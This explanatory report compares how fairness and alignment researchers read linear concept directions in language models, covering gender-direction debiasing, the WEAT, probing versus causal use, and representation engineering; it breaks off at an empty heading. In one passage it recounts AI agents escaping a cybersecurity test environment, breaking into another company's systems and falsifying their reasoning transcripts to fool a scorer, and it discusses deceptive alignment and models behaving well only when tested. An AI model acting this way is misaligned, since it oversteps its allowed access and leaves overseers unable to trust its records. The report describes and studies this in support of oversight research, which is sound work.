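# How fairness researchers and alignment researchers read the same interpretability findings

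## Directions inside language models, and the two communities that study them

A language model is a program that predicts text. To calculate with words, it first turns them into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. Each vector corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. Researchers have found that many concepts, including gender, race, sentiment and truth, vary along straight lines in these spaces. For example, moving a point one way along such a line makes it more "female" or more "positive", and moving it the other way does the opposite. Researchers call such a line a direction, and they call the general idea that models encode concepts as directions the linear representation hypothesis.

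Fairness researchers study how AI systems harm or disadvantage people and social groups, and they have mostly treated these directions as records of social bias to be measured and corrected. Alignment researchers study whether capable AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and they have mostly treated the same directions as a way to see what a model is computing and to change it. Both groups use the same mathematics, which requires little more than school algebra.

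### Word embeddings and activations

The early findings came from word embeddings. An embedding gives each word one fixed vector, which a program learns from the words that tend to occur nearby. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a public embedding trained on Google News, which has a 300-number vector for each of three million English words and terms. Words with similar meanings have vectors that are close together, and the differences between vectors also carry meaning. For example, "man" minus "woman" roughly equals "king" minus "queen", and adding "France" minus "Paris" to "Tokyo" gives a vector close to "Japan". The difference between "man" and "woman" is a direction, and Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that the positions of occupation words along it follow gender stereotypes.

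Using one vector per word is limiting because "bank" gets the same numbers in a sentence about rivers as in one about money. Current language models start from embeddings and pass them through a stack of layers, each of which updates the vector for every token (a word or a piece of one) based on the text before it. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. Researchers often keep only the last token's activation, because the model predicts the next word from that position. *FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a method for reducing bias while a model runs, does this. An activation depends on everything the model has read so far, so it can hold information that belongs to no single word, such as whether a statement is true.

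### Finding a direction, and three things to do with it

A single pair of words like "man" and "woman" is a thin basis for a direction, so researchers usually average over many texts. They collect two groups of texts that differ in the concept of interest, run the model on both, record the activations at the same layer, average each group and subtract one average from the other. Dividing the result by its own length gives a direction of length one:

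direction = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) ÷ length of that difference

The recipe needs little data. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a large comparison of methods for detecting and steering concepts, used 144 texts per concept, half with the concept and half without it. Li and colleagues used 110 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair contained the same question, with a stereotyped answer in one and a neutral answer in the other.

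For simplicity, suppose an activation has just two numbers. The first group averages (2, 1) and the second averages (0, 1). The difference is (2, 0), and dividing it by its length, 2, gives the direction (1, 0). Along this direction, the two averages score 2 and 0, with a midpoint of 1. Now suppose a new text has the activation (1.5, 3).

| Operation | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 1.5 × 1 + 3 × 0 | 1.5, above the midpoint, so first group |
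| Erasing | (1.5, 3) − 1.5 × (1, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Moving to the midpoint | (0, 3) + 1 × (1, 0) | (1, 3) |
| Steering by +1 | (1.5, 3) + 1 × (1, 0) | (2.5, 3) |

A classifier that reads a concept in this way is a probe. Many probes learn their direction through training instead of taking it from averages, but the reading step has the same form. Erasing removes the part of the vector that lies along the direction, and steering adds to that part. Every row uses the same (1, 0) and leaves the 3 unchanged. One vector can also serve several purposes in practice. Wu and colleagues multiply an activation by the mean-difference vector to detect a concept, and add the same vector to the activation to steer.

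A fairness researcher who finds a gender direction in order to remove it has also built a gender detector and a way to make a model's output more gendered. Similarly, an alignment researcher with a steering vector for some trait also has a measure of that trait. The two researchers differ in their purpose and in the evidence they would accept that they had achieved it.

In the example, erasure gives every text a score of 0, which is also where the second group sits. Later layers can then no longer distinguish the groups along this line, but they may process every text as though it came from the second group. Moving each vector to the midpoint avoids that. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) chose the midpoint version when they tried to stop models from treating job applicants differently by race and gender. They did so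 because plain erasure had left some models, such as Google's Gemma-3, unable to give a valid answer in preliminary tests.

The subtraction always gives a direction, but not always the intended one. According to *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), the difference roughly isolates the concept when everything else about the texts has a similar average in both groups. The example met this condition because the second number averaged 1 in both groups. Suppose instead that the second number tracks text length and the first group's texts are longer on average, so that the averages are (2, 3) and (0, 1). The direction is then diagonal, about (0.71, 0.71), and the midpoint scores about 2.1. A long text at (0, 4) scores about 2.8 and is classified in the first group, even though its first number, which represents the concept, equals the second group's average.

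This kind of mixing is common. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, overlapping vocabulary, answer format and task framing as things that often differ between the two groups along with the concept. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) treats mean-difference vectors in general as carrying several concepts. By the same logic, a "race" direction built from first names could also pick up social class or age, and a "truth" direction could pick up whatever else distinguishes the true statements in the sample.

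### Readable, used, harmful

Researchers who argue over these findings often conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that a concept can be read from a model's activations, that the model uses it, and that using it does harm.

To show that a concept is readable, a researcher needs a probe that works on unseen texts and clearly beats always guessing the more common label. Even then, a flexible enough probe may have learned a pattern that has nothing to do with how the model works. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier experiments by Hewitt and Liang in which probes beat chance on linguistically meaningless labels.

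Showing that the model uses the concept requires an intervention. Elazar and colleagues intervened on BERT, an older language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a probe for a grammatical property, erased the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could do better than guessing. Then they tested whether BERT could still predict words. Any deletion does some damage, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. They also restored the erased property and retrained the model's last step, to see whether losing that property alone explained the worse predictions.

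Removing information about broad parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) cut BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while random deletions left it at 89.7%. A probe could identify where phrases begin 85% of the time, against 59% for guessing, yet erasing that information moved accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.2%. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, the same erasure lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The predictions therefore hardly depended on this information at that point in the network. Elazar and colleagues suggest that an earlier layer may already have processed it, so a test of whether a model uses information applies only to the place tested.

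Later work has found the same gap in newer models. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a probe that separates true from false statements and broke the model's activations into thousands of features. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 that most affected the model's answer of "True" or "False". Deleting features that were on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that were only on the probe's list flipped about 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, followed six sizes of the open Pythia models through training. A probe could read the chosen variable almost perfectly from the earliest stage examined, but in 43 of 48 combinations of model size and training stage, pushing along the probe's direction had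 no clear effect beyond that of a random push. Xun tried only the simplest kind of push, at a single place in the network, so more elaborate steering might have had a clearer effect.

A model can also use information that probes can barely read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, swapping some middle-layer activations changed the model's answer, although probes could read little about the count from them. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use the information. A direction that detects a concept well also may not steer the model well. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, mean differences were among the best methods for detecting a concept, but asking for the concept in the prompt steered the model better than any intervention on its activations.

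Measuring vectors alone cannot establish whether a model harms people. A model has to use gender to translate "she", for example, and this harms nobody. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to remove the link between "receptionist" and "female" but keep the one between "queen" and "female". Deciding which links to remove requires a standard from outside the model and evidence that the model falls short of it.

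That evidence differs with the kind of harm. Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds a job, a loan or some other good from members of a group, so the natural test is to compare outcomes for people who are otherwise alike. For example, Karvonen and Marks compare how often a model recommends interviews for applicants whose materials differ only in signals of race or gender. Representational harm occurs when a system demeans, stereotypes or erases a group, regardless of any decision that follows, and researchers tend to rely on human judgement to identify it. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked ten crowd workers whether each analogy their embedding produced reflected a stereotype. They also described a hypothetical search engine that ranks John's web page above Mary's because male names lie closer to computing terms, but they inferred this effect from the embedding's geometry and did not measure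 it.

Alignment research faces the same gap. Being able to read a "deception" direction in a model does not show that the model has deceived anyone, let alone that the deception harmed anyone.

### The two communities

Surveys of the field usually compare two broader groups, AI ethics and AI safety, of which fairness research and alignment research are large parts. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) traces AI ethics to studies of working systems that documented discrimination in face analysis, health care and web search. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) adds its academic roots in critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. The two main AI ethics conferences, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society), both began in 2018, though many fairness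 papers also appear at the large machine-learning and language-technology conferences. The central worry in AI ethics is that systems already in use absorb historical inequality and spread it. A researcher with that worry would naturally ask how a gender direction will affect women and men.

Roytburg and Miller trace alignment research to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that AI far more capable than people might escape human control and even cause human extinction. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then turned such fears into engineering questions, such as how to supervise a system whose work people cannot easily check. The field has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and new results often come out as preprints or blog posts. To sample it for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) therefore had to supplement peer-reviewed work with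 papers and preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. The field's central worry is that a capable system will pursue something other than what people intended, and that its outputs will not reveal this. Activations therefore look valuable as a second source of information, and Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) made reading and controlling them into a research programme in *Representation Engineering*.

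Both communities say they want AI systems to be less opaque, but they tend to mean different things by this. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics researchers were concerned about explanations that are missing, unsuitable or of no practical use to people facing an automated decision. Safety researchers more often aimed to understand, monitor and control the system itself.

Neither community can claim the tools as its own. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes an older group of language researchers who were interpreting word vectors after 2013 and probing neural networks for grammar from about 2016. The alignment-linked group arrived later, taking its label, "mechanistic interpretability", from Chris Olah's 2020 work on image models and turning to language models in 2021. Until mid-2023, most of its findings circulated on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups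 and at invitation-only workshops. Some researchers in the older group complained that the newcomers were reinventing known methods. The BERT experiments of Elazar and colleagues belong to the older tradition and were about grammar, rather than fairness or alignment.

Saphra and Wiegreffe sort interpretability papers by their lead authors' background and professional network. This report instead classifies papers as fairness or alignment research by their stated aim, with venue and vocabulary as supporting evidence. Vocabulary is a fair clue because Silva and Oduro found that safety abstracts tend to name what a model does ("attacks", "outputs"), while ethics abstracts tend to name who is affected ("groups", "bias"). A paper's method does not determine its classification. *FairSteer* uses steering techniques familiar from alignment work, but it is a fairness paper because it aims to make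 answers less biased. *Representation Engineering* contains a section on fairness but is an alignment paper because its stated aim is to make AI systems more transparent and safer. The choice of rule matters for Karvonen and Marks's study. A rule based on networks might well classify it as alignment research, because Marks works at the AI company Anthropic and their tools come largely from alignment research. This report classifies it as fairness research because its stated aim is fairer hiring decisions.

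Researchers would be even harder to sort than papers, since many work on both subjects. Among authors with at least two papers in Roytburg and Miller's collection, 51% were classed as "mixed". That probably overstates how many are seriously involved in both fields, because the classification relies on keyword matches, and a single paper with a term from each field's list is enough to make an author "mixed".

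## The fairness reading: a direction as a record of social bias

Fairness researchers trace a gender direction to the training text. The stereotypes of the people who wrote that text influenced which words they put near each other, so the vectors contain those stereotypes. A direction is therefore evidence of what a model has learned. Developers build search engines, translators and résumé filters on these vectors, often without checking them. Because so many products use the same vectors, the direction also looks like a good place to make a correction.

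### The gender direction in Google News

Bolukbasi and colleagues gave this reading its standard form in 2016. They took ten pairs of words, including "she" and "he", "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John", and in each pair subtracted one word's vector from the other's. The ten differences were not parallel, so they used principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of vectors varies most. One line accounted for most of the variation, far more than any line would among ten random vectors, and they took it as the gender direction.

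They also asked crowd workers for words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and words that are gendered by stereotype, such as "sewing" and "football". Sorting the words by whether they were closer to "she" or "he" matched the crowd's labels for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotyped ones. Both kinds of gender therefore lie along much the same direction, so deleting gender from every word would also remove it from words like "waitress", where it is part of the definition.

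Among occupations, the words closest to "she" were "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", and those closest to "he" were "maestro", "skipper" and "protege". Ten crowd workers in the United States rated how stereotyped each occupation was, and their ratings correlated moderately (0.51) with the words' positions. A second embedding, trained with a different method on web pages, put the occupations in a similar order (a correlation of 0.81), so the pattern was not limited to Google News. Bolukbasi and colleagues also used a program to generate 150 analogies from "she" and "he". At least half of the ten workers judged 29 of them to be stereotyped, including "she" is to "he" as "nurse" is to "surgeon".

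Simple word counts would have missed some of this bias. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", presumably because writers mention a nurse's gender when readers would not expect it, yet the vector for "nurse" is closer to "female" than to "male". The embedding reflects an assumption that the writers mostly left unstated, which is some of the best evidence for calling the direction a record of social bias.

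To put a number on the bias, Bolukbasi and colleagues used the cosine, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. Their measure of direct bias takes the words that ought to be neutral and averages the size of their cosines with the gender direction, g:

direct bias = average of |cos(word, g)|^c

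The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. With c at 0, any overlap with the direction counts as full bias, which might suit a college admissions system. With c at 1, the 327 occupation words scored 0.08. Random vectors of 300 numbers would average about 0.05, so the typical occupation word overlaps with the direction only slightly more than a random vector would, and the stereotypes are clearest at the extremes.

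Neutral words can also be linked to each other through gender, which Bolukbasi and colleagues call indirect bias. "Receptionist" lies much closer to "softball" than to "football", for instance. They measured this by removing the gender component from both words, rescaling the vectors to length one and checking how much of the similarity had gone:

share due to gender = (similarity before − similarity after) ÷ similarity before

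Gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball", but almost none of the similarity between "pitcher" and "softball". Measuring gender's share matters because two words that both lean male, such as "mathematician" and "geometry", may be similar for reasons unrelated to gender.

### Neutralise, then equalise

The correction starts with a list of words that are gendered by meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to pick out 218 of them, then trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the embedding's terms. They treated all other terms as neutral. They acknowledged that the choice was partly subjective, since words like "rabbi" and "beard" usually apply to men but have exceptions.

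The method then has two steps. Neutralising removes the gender component from each neutral word's vector and rescales what is left to length one. Equalising deals with pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", which should differ only in gender. It averages the non-gender parts of the two vectors, gives both words that average, and sets their gender components to equal and opposite values. In the invented example below, the first of the three numbers is the gender component.

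| Stage | babysit | grandmother | grandfather | Similarity of "babysit" to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.28, 0, 0.96) | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.94 and −0.17 |
| Neutralised | (0, 0, 1) | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.80 and 0 |
| Equalised | (0, 0, 1) | (0.82, 0.4, 0.4) | (−0.82, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.40 and 0.40 |

Neutralising alone leaves "babysit" much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", because the vectors for those two words also differ outside the gender direction. Equalising makes "babysit" exactly as close to one as to the other. But it also removes useful differences, such as the one that arises because "grandfather" is also a verb meaning to exempt someone from a new rule. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore offered a softer version that stays closer to the original vectors, but it reduced the bias less.

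With the full method, the share of analogies that crowd workers judged stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. The completion of "he is to doctor as she is to" changed from "nurse" to "physician". The corrected embedding still produced appropriate analogies, such as the one pairing ovarian with prostate cancer, and scores on three standard tests of embedding quality moved by less than half a point. Indirect bias also seemed to decrease, with "infielder" and "major leaguer" replacing "receptionist" near the softball end, though the researchers had no ground truth to check this against.

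This result appealed to developers in 2016 because an easy edit to one file removed most of the visible stereotypes with almost no loss of quality. But the main test generated its analogies from the same difference between "she" and "he" that the method had just edited, and Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg later found that stereotyped words still clustered together after the edit. Bolukbasi and colleagues also found "parliamentarian" and "lawyer" at one end of a line from whites to minorities and "butler" and "footballer" at the other, but they left race for future work.

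### The word embedding association test

Crowd ratings show that people recognise the stereotypes in an embedding. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, *Science*, 2017) compared embeddings with prejudices that psychologists had already measured. It adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people pair concepts faster when the concepts seem to them to belong together. The adapted version, the word embedding association test (WEAT), replaces reaction times with cosine similarities between word vectors.

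It needs two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. In the best-known case X is a set of European American first names, Y is a set of African American first names, A is pleasant words and B is unpleasant words. Each name gets an association score:

s(name) = mean cosine with the words in A − mean cosine with the words in B

The effect size compares the two sets of names:

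d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) ÷ standard deviation of s over all the names

To judge whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers split the same names into two equal sets in other ways and compared the resulting gaps with the original one.

They applied this to an embedding trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. With 32 names in each set, the European American names were closer to the pleasant words (d = 1.41), and the chance of a random split of the names producing an effect that large was about one in a hundred million. The original experiment with people gave d = 1.17, but Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the two numbers directly, because the "subjects" in their test are words. The formula also caps d at 2, and d reflects how cleanly the two sets separate, so a small but consistent gap in cosines can produce a high value.

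They also tested names from a field experiment in which economists sent nearly 5,000 résumés to employers, varying only the candidates' names. Candidates with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview offer. The European American names showed the same association with pleasant words (d = 1.50 or 1.28, depending on the word list). This fits the idea that implicit associations contribute to discrimination in hiring, but it does not show that they caused the employers' choices.

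Every implicit association that Caliskan and colleagues tried to replicate appeared in the vectors. They describe the associations a program learns from text as sometimes morally neutral, sometimes problematic, as with race, and sometimes simply accurate. A neutral example is that the vectors associated flowers with pleasantness more than insects (effect size d = 1.50). As an example of accuracy, they scored 50 occupation words by how strongly the vectors associated them with women, and the scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each job in US employment figures.

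Flowers and first names get nearly the same score, so the score alone doesn't show whether a preference is harmless or racist. An association can also be both accurate and problematic. The link between "nurse" and "female" matches the workforce and is also a stereotype, and whether it does damage depends on how people use it.

### Harm before any decision

Fairness researchers can count an embedding's stereotypes as representational harm, even though the embedding makes no decisions about people and so does no allocative harm by itself. Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research brought both terms to a wide technical audience in a 2017 keynote, which Gizmodo reported. According to the web page *bias i*, she described allocative harm as immediate and easy to quantify, and representational harm as long-term, diffuse and hard to formalise.

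The argument for counting the second kind comes from the study of language in society. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) points out that people learn largely through language what groups exist and what to expect of them. Stereotypes of Black women in literature and news media, for example, have long served to justify treating them badly. A system that repeats such stereotypes helps to keep a social hierarchy in place, even if no one can trace a particular lost job to it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the people described may come to see themselves and their communities differently. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) uses the example of biased word representations to argue that they can also narrow the futures people imagine for themselves, whether or not they lead to unfair hiring.

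Flattering stereotypes also count as bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that associating women with "attractive" can hurt them if it weakens their association with "professional". *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines stereotyping to include positive and neutral statements. By its definition, a statement stereotypes a group if it treats the members as alike, as different from others, and as proper members because they have the trait.

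Corvi and colleagues also separate what a system does from what its behaviour causes. For them, representational harm is the entrenchment of a harmful hierarchy, which occurs when the system produces its output. This supports the claim that harm can come before any decision. It also implies that a vector nobody uses has harmed nobody yet, because it has produced no output. The vector's stereotype becomes harmful when it shapes something a person encounters, such as a completed analogy, a translation or a ranking.

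### Correct the vectors, or something else?

Bolukbasi and colleagues addressed the objection that if an embedding merely reflects society, people should correct society rather than the embedding. They answered that computer systems increasingly depend on embeddings, so a corrected one could help "in a small way", and that machine learning should at least not amplify existing bias. They accepted that the link between "computer programmer" and "he" might be a useful statistic in some applications, but given the risks, they recommended erring on the side of neutrality.

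Caliskan and colleagues drew a different practical conclusion from very similar evidence. They doubted that every kind of bias has an algebraic form that a program could remove. They recommended stating explicitly what behaviour is acceptable and enforcing it where the system makes decisions, rather than cleaning the vectors. Mathematical rules against discrimination are one way to do this. Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots* quotes Narayanan as saying "we should treat biases as part of the language". Bryson (2016) compared the situation to raising children, who may also pick up prejudice just by learning to speak but can be told explicitly that every person matters equally. Enforcing rules at the point of decision keeps the accurate associations, but someone must write good rules for each use, whereas correcting the embedding helps even developers who never think about the problem.

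Both approaches assume that researchers know which harm they are preventing. Blodgett and colleagues checked this by reading 146 papers on bias in language technology, 54 of which dealt with embeddings. Thirty papers gave allocative harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Many described a stereotype in a model and then described a hypothetical effect on résumé filtering. Blodgett and colleagues said this was especially common in work on embeddings and quoted Bolukbasi and colleagues as an example. About a third of the papers gave no ethical reason for calling the behaviour they studied a bias.

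Blodgett and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers say which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. They also want researchers to draw on existing scholarship about language and hierarchy, treat representational harm as serious in its own right, and work with the communities that a system affects. The last recommendation is about power, because technologists who improve a dataset or correct a vector remain in charge and take for granted that the system should exist. Blodgett and colleagues think its existence should be open to question.

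Blodgett and colleagues give the example of African-American English, which some systems for detecting toxic posts score as more offensive than other varieties of English. An engineer could treat this as an accuracy problem and adjust the scores. They argue that the high scores also repeat an old judgement that Black speakers' English is defective, and that this judgement harms those speakers in schools, housing and courts. Someone who knows that history would also ask who decided what counts as offensive, and how people are harmed when they lose their posts or change how they write.

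This criticism weakens the evidence offered for debiasing more than the case for doing it. If representational harm matters on its own, as Blodgett and colleagues insist, then an embedding that produces fewer sexist analogies is an improvement even if it changes no hiring decision. They also describe campaigns for gender-fair language, whose supporters hope that fairer wording will lead to greater social equality. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026), which uses "erasure" to mean failing to recognise a group, cautions that changing language alone will not undo unjust social arrangements. The two positions are compatible as long as nobody presents debiased embeddings as a complete remedy.

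### The same dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers who favour correction have moved from word embeddings to activations. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied the 2016 method to ten language models. They took pairs such as "He is" and "She is", found the main direction in which they differed, and removed it from late layers. They also tested two other approaches, editing the model's parameters and asking for unbiased answers in the prompt. Across the four techniques, correcting one kind of bias sometimes worked, but it often worsened another kind or made the model less coherent. A developer who corrects gender bias and then checks only for gender bias could therefore miss new harm to a religious group.

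*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) reports more hopeful results. In most settings, a steering vector learned on one prediction task also reduced racial bias on another, which suggests that the model uses a similar representation of race for both. Steering mostly reduced the direct effect of race, and did much less to reduce the effect of features correlated with it. This resembles the gap between direct and indirect bias in the 2016 work, since removing a group label does little about the features that correlate with it.

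Fairness researchers can also use a direction to audit a model without repairing it. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes pushing a model along gender and race directions in small steps while it makes a decision, to see whether the decision changes. This kind of audit comes closer to what Blodgett and colleagues asked for because it starts from a particular decision. People still have to decide how much change would be wrong.

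Critics have concentrated on that missing standard. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, argue that "bias" always means deviation from something, and that writers often don't say from what. The law can supply a standard for a hiring system, but there may be none for open-ended writing, so they would rather ask what position a model takes and who is answerable for it. *Justice After Identity* (2026) similarly holds that every allegation of bias relies on some idea of justice. The 2016 method had a clear standard, requiring neutral words to be equally close to both halves of every gendered pair. But a few researchers chose that standard and the list of words it applied to. It also has no obvious equivalent for race or religion, where no dictionary separates legitimate associations from unfair ones.

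The field has been slow to address this. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers and found that 82% gave no working definition of bias beyond technical ones. Gender featured in 80% of the papers and race or ethnicity in 30%. Only 11% recommended ways to apply their findings in real systems. Researchers' measurements also depend on which biases they think to look for. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) introduced a way to search for biases automatically, and gives the example of an American expert who would not think to test for caste. Some engineers have responded by changing their vocabulary. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the documentation for a fairness toolkit, defines unfairness in terms of harm to people and avoids the words "bias" and "debiasing" when describing what the toolkit does.

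Other critics, such as Balayn and Gürses in a 2021 report on European Union policy, warn that relying on debiasing leaves political questions to the technicians who build the systems (described in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, 2026). Silva and Oduro argue that harm comes from how people build and use a system as well as from the model, so addressing anti-Blackness requires more than testing for discrimination. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), a review that compares software engineering with the human sciences, found 20 human-sciences articles that criticised treating social problems as technical ones. Seven argued that some technologies, such as surveillance systems, can never be fair, and questioned whether anyone should develop them.

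## The alignment reading: a direction as a view of what the model is computing

Fairness researchers can usually see the harm they study in a system's outputs, such as a sexist analogy or a rejected application. The failure that alignment researchers fear most may not show up in outputs, so they want evidence from inside the model.

### Evidence that does not depend on the model's words

Developers mostly oversee a model by reading its answers and, in newer models, its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Either can mislead. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As Henry recounts in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), researchers from two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened.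 Their main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. The agents had looked for ways to edit or delete those transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out having missed better ones. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the model's activations.

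A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass any number of tests, and a model can leave a step out of its written reasoning. Alignment researchers therefore examine the model's activations, which carry whatever information led to its answer. If researchers have found the direction for "this is a test", they can check for it whether or not the model mentions a test.

The break-in gives this argument only limited support, because OpenAI reports that its monitor for written reasoning, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. A stronger reason for reading activations is that written reasoning may be becoming less useful for monitoring. Lindsey, of Anthropic, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without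 writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute similarly warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful ways of monitoring AI systems could get worse as the systems develop.

### Why an unlabelled concept counts as good news

Alignment researchers once doubted that an AI system could grasp what people value, because instructions leave so much unsaid. Zou and colleagues recall the example of a system that is told to cure cancer and might give many people cancer to get more experimental subjects. Language models have eased this worry. They learn mainly by predicting text, without anyone labeling which sentences are honest or which situations give someone power, yet researchers can later find directions for these concepts in the model. The model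 has already learned the concepts, so nobody has to define them from scratch.

*A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026), for example, reports a small set of internal patterns in Claude, each tied to a particular word, that can be active when the model does not write the word. These patterns emerged during training rather than by design, and Claude can report on them when asked. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that for decades most people assumed nobody could find out what such models were thinking, so a concept that appears unprompted and in readable form is a welcome surprise.

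People can label only what they can judge, and their labels contain their mistakes. Zou and colleagues prefer unlabelled examples partly for this reason, and expect it to matter more once models represent things that people do not yet understand. A fairness researcher might reply that people also wrote the training text, so leaving out the labels removes only one source of human bias. The 2023 paper cites the 2016 study of the gender direction, but as an early sign that networks learn meaningful structure on their own.

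Alignment researchers fear that a model could use these same concepts to deceive. A model needs some representation of what is true both to answer honestly and to lie consistently. A representation of being tested can help it cooperate with a test or cheat on one. As models got better at following instructions, many researchers therefore stopped asking whether an AI system could understand human values and began asking whether it was only pretending to share them. They fear deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well until it is powerful enough to pursue its real goals. No amount of good behaviour rules this out, because a deceptive system would behave well too.

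Zou and colleagues wrote that their methods gave researchers some ability to address deceptive alignment, which they considered historically the hardest problem of its kind. They also warned that this claim could make people worry less about deceptive alignment, which may lead companies and countries to race harder to build powerful systems.

### How representation engineering finds and uses a direction

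*Representation Engineering* studies concepts rather than individual neurons and connections, much as a psychologist can study memory without tracing each nerve cell. Its basic procedure, linear artificial tomography, is broadly modeled on brain scanning.

Researchers first write contrasting prompts. To find a concept such as happiness, they ask the model to consider the amount of happiness in a series of scenarios. To find a behaviour such as honesty, they ask it to pretend to be an honest person, and then a dishonest person, making the same statement. They then record the activations, usually at the last token for a concept and at every token of the response for a behaviour. They pair the activations, subtract one member of each pair from the other and rescale the differences. Zou and colleagues apply principal component analysis to these differences, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did in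 2016. They call the resulting direction a reading vector and use it to score new texts, like any other probe.

If every pair is subtracted in the same order, such as honest minus dishonest, principal component analysis can miss the difference that all the pairs share, because it looks for variation around the average. Suppose four pairs give the differences (0.8, 0.6), (0.8, −0.6), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). The first number is the consistent effect of honesty, but only the second number varies, so the analysis returns the direction (0, 1). Reversing every other difference gives (0.8, 0.6), (−0.8, 0.6), (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6). Now only the first number varies, so the analysis returns (1, 0).

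The calculation is very close to the one behind the 2016 gender direction:

| Step | Gender direction, 2016 | Representation engineering, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" | Usually 5 to 128 pairs of prompts |
| Vectors | One fixed embedding per word | Activations from a chosen layer and token |
| Calculation | Subtract within pairs, then take the main line of variation | The same, after rescaling the differences |
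| Reading | A word's position along the line | An activation's position along the line |
| Changing | Remove the gender component from neutral words, once | Add, subtract or remove the component while the model runs |

Moving from words to activations lets researchers look for an act, such as lying, as well as a property of a word.

Zou and colleagues call the procedure unsupervised, meaning that they find the line without labels. But they still choose the concept and usually name it in the prompt, and accuracy fell sharply on one set of scenarios when they left that prompt out. They also use labelled examples to choose the best layer and to decide which end of the line means "honest", since the analysis doesn't determine this.

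The simplest way to control the model is to steer it with the reading vector. A second method runs each input under two opposite prompts and uses the difference between the resulting activations. It has a stronger effect but takes more than three times as much computation. A third trains a small add-on to the model that imitates the effect, so the finished model runs at almost its normal speed. Zou and colleagues used this third method to make a model less power-seeking and less immoral in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that score how players behave. Over 30 games, the smaller of two Llama-2 chat models fell from 106.2 to 100.0 on power and from 100.2 to 93.5 on immorality, while earning almost the same reward as before. Pushing the model the other way raised both scores. The shifts were modest, but they occurred in games that the researchers had not used to build the add-on.

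### The StereoSet experiment

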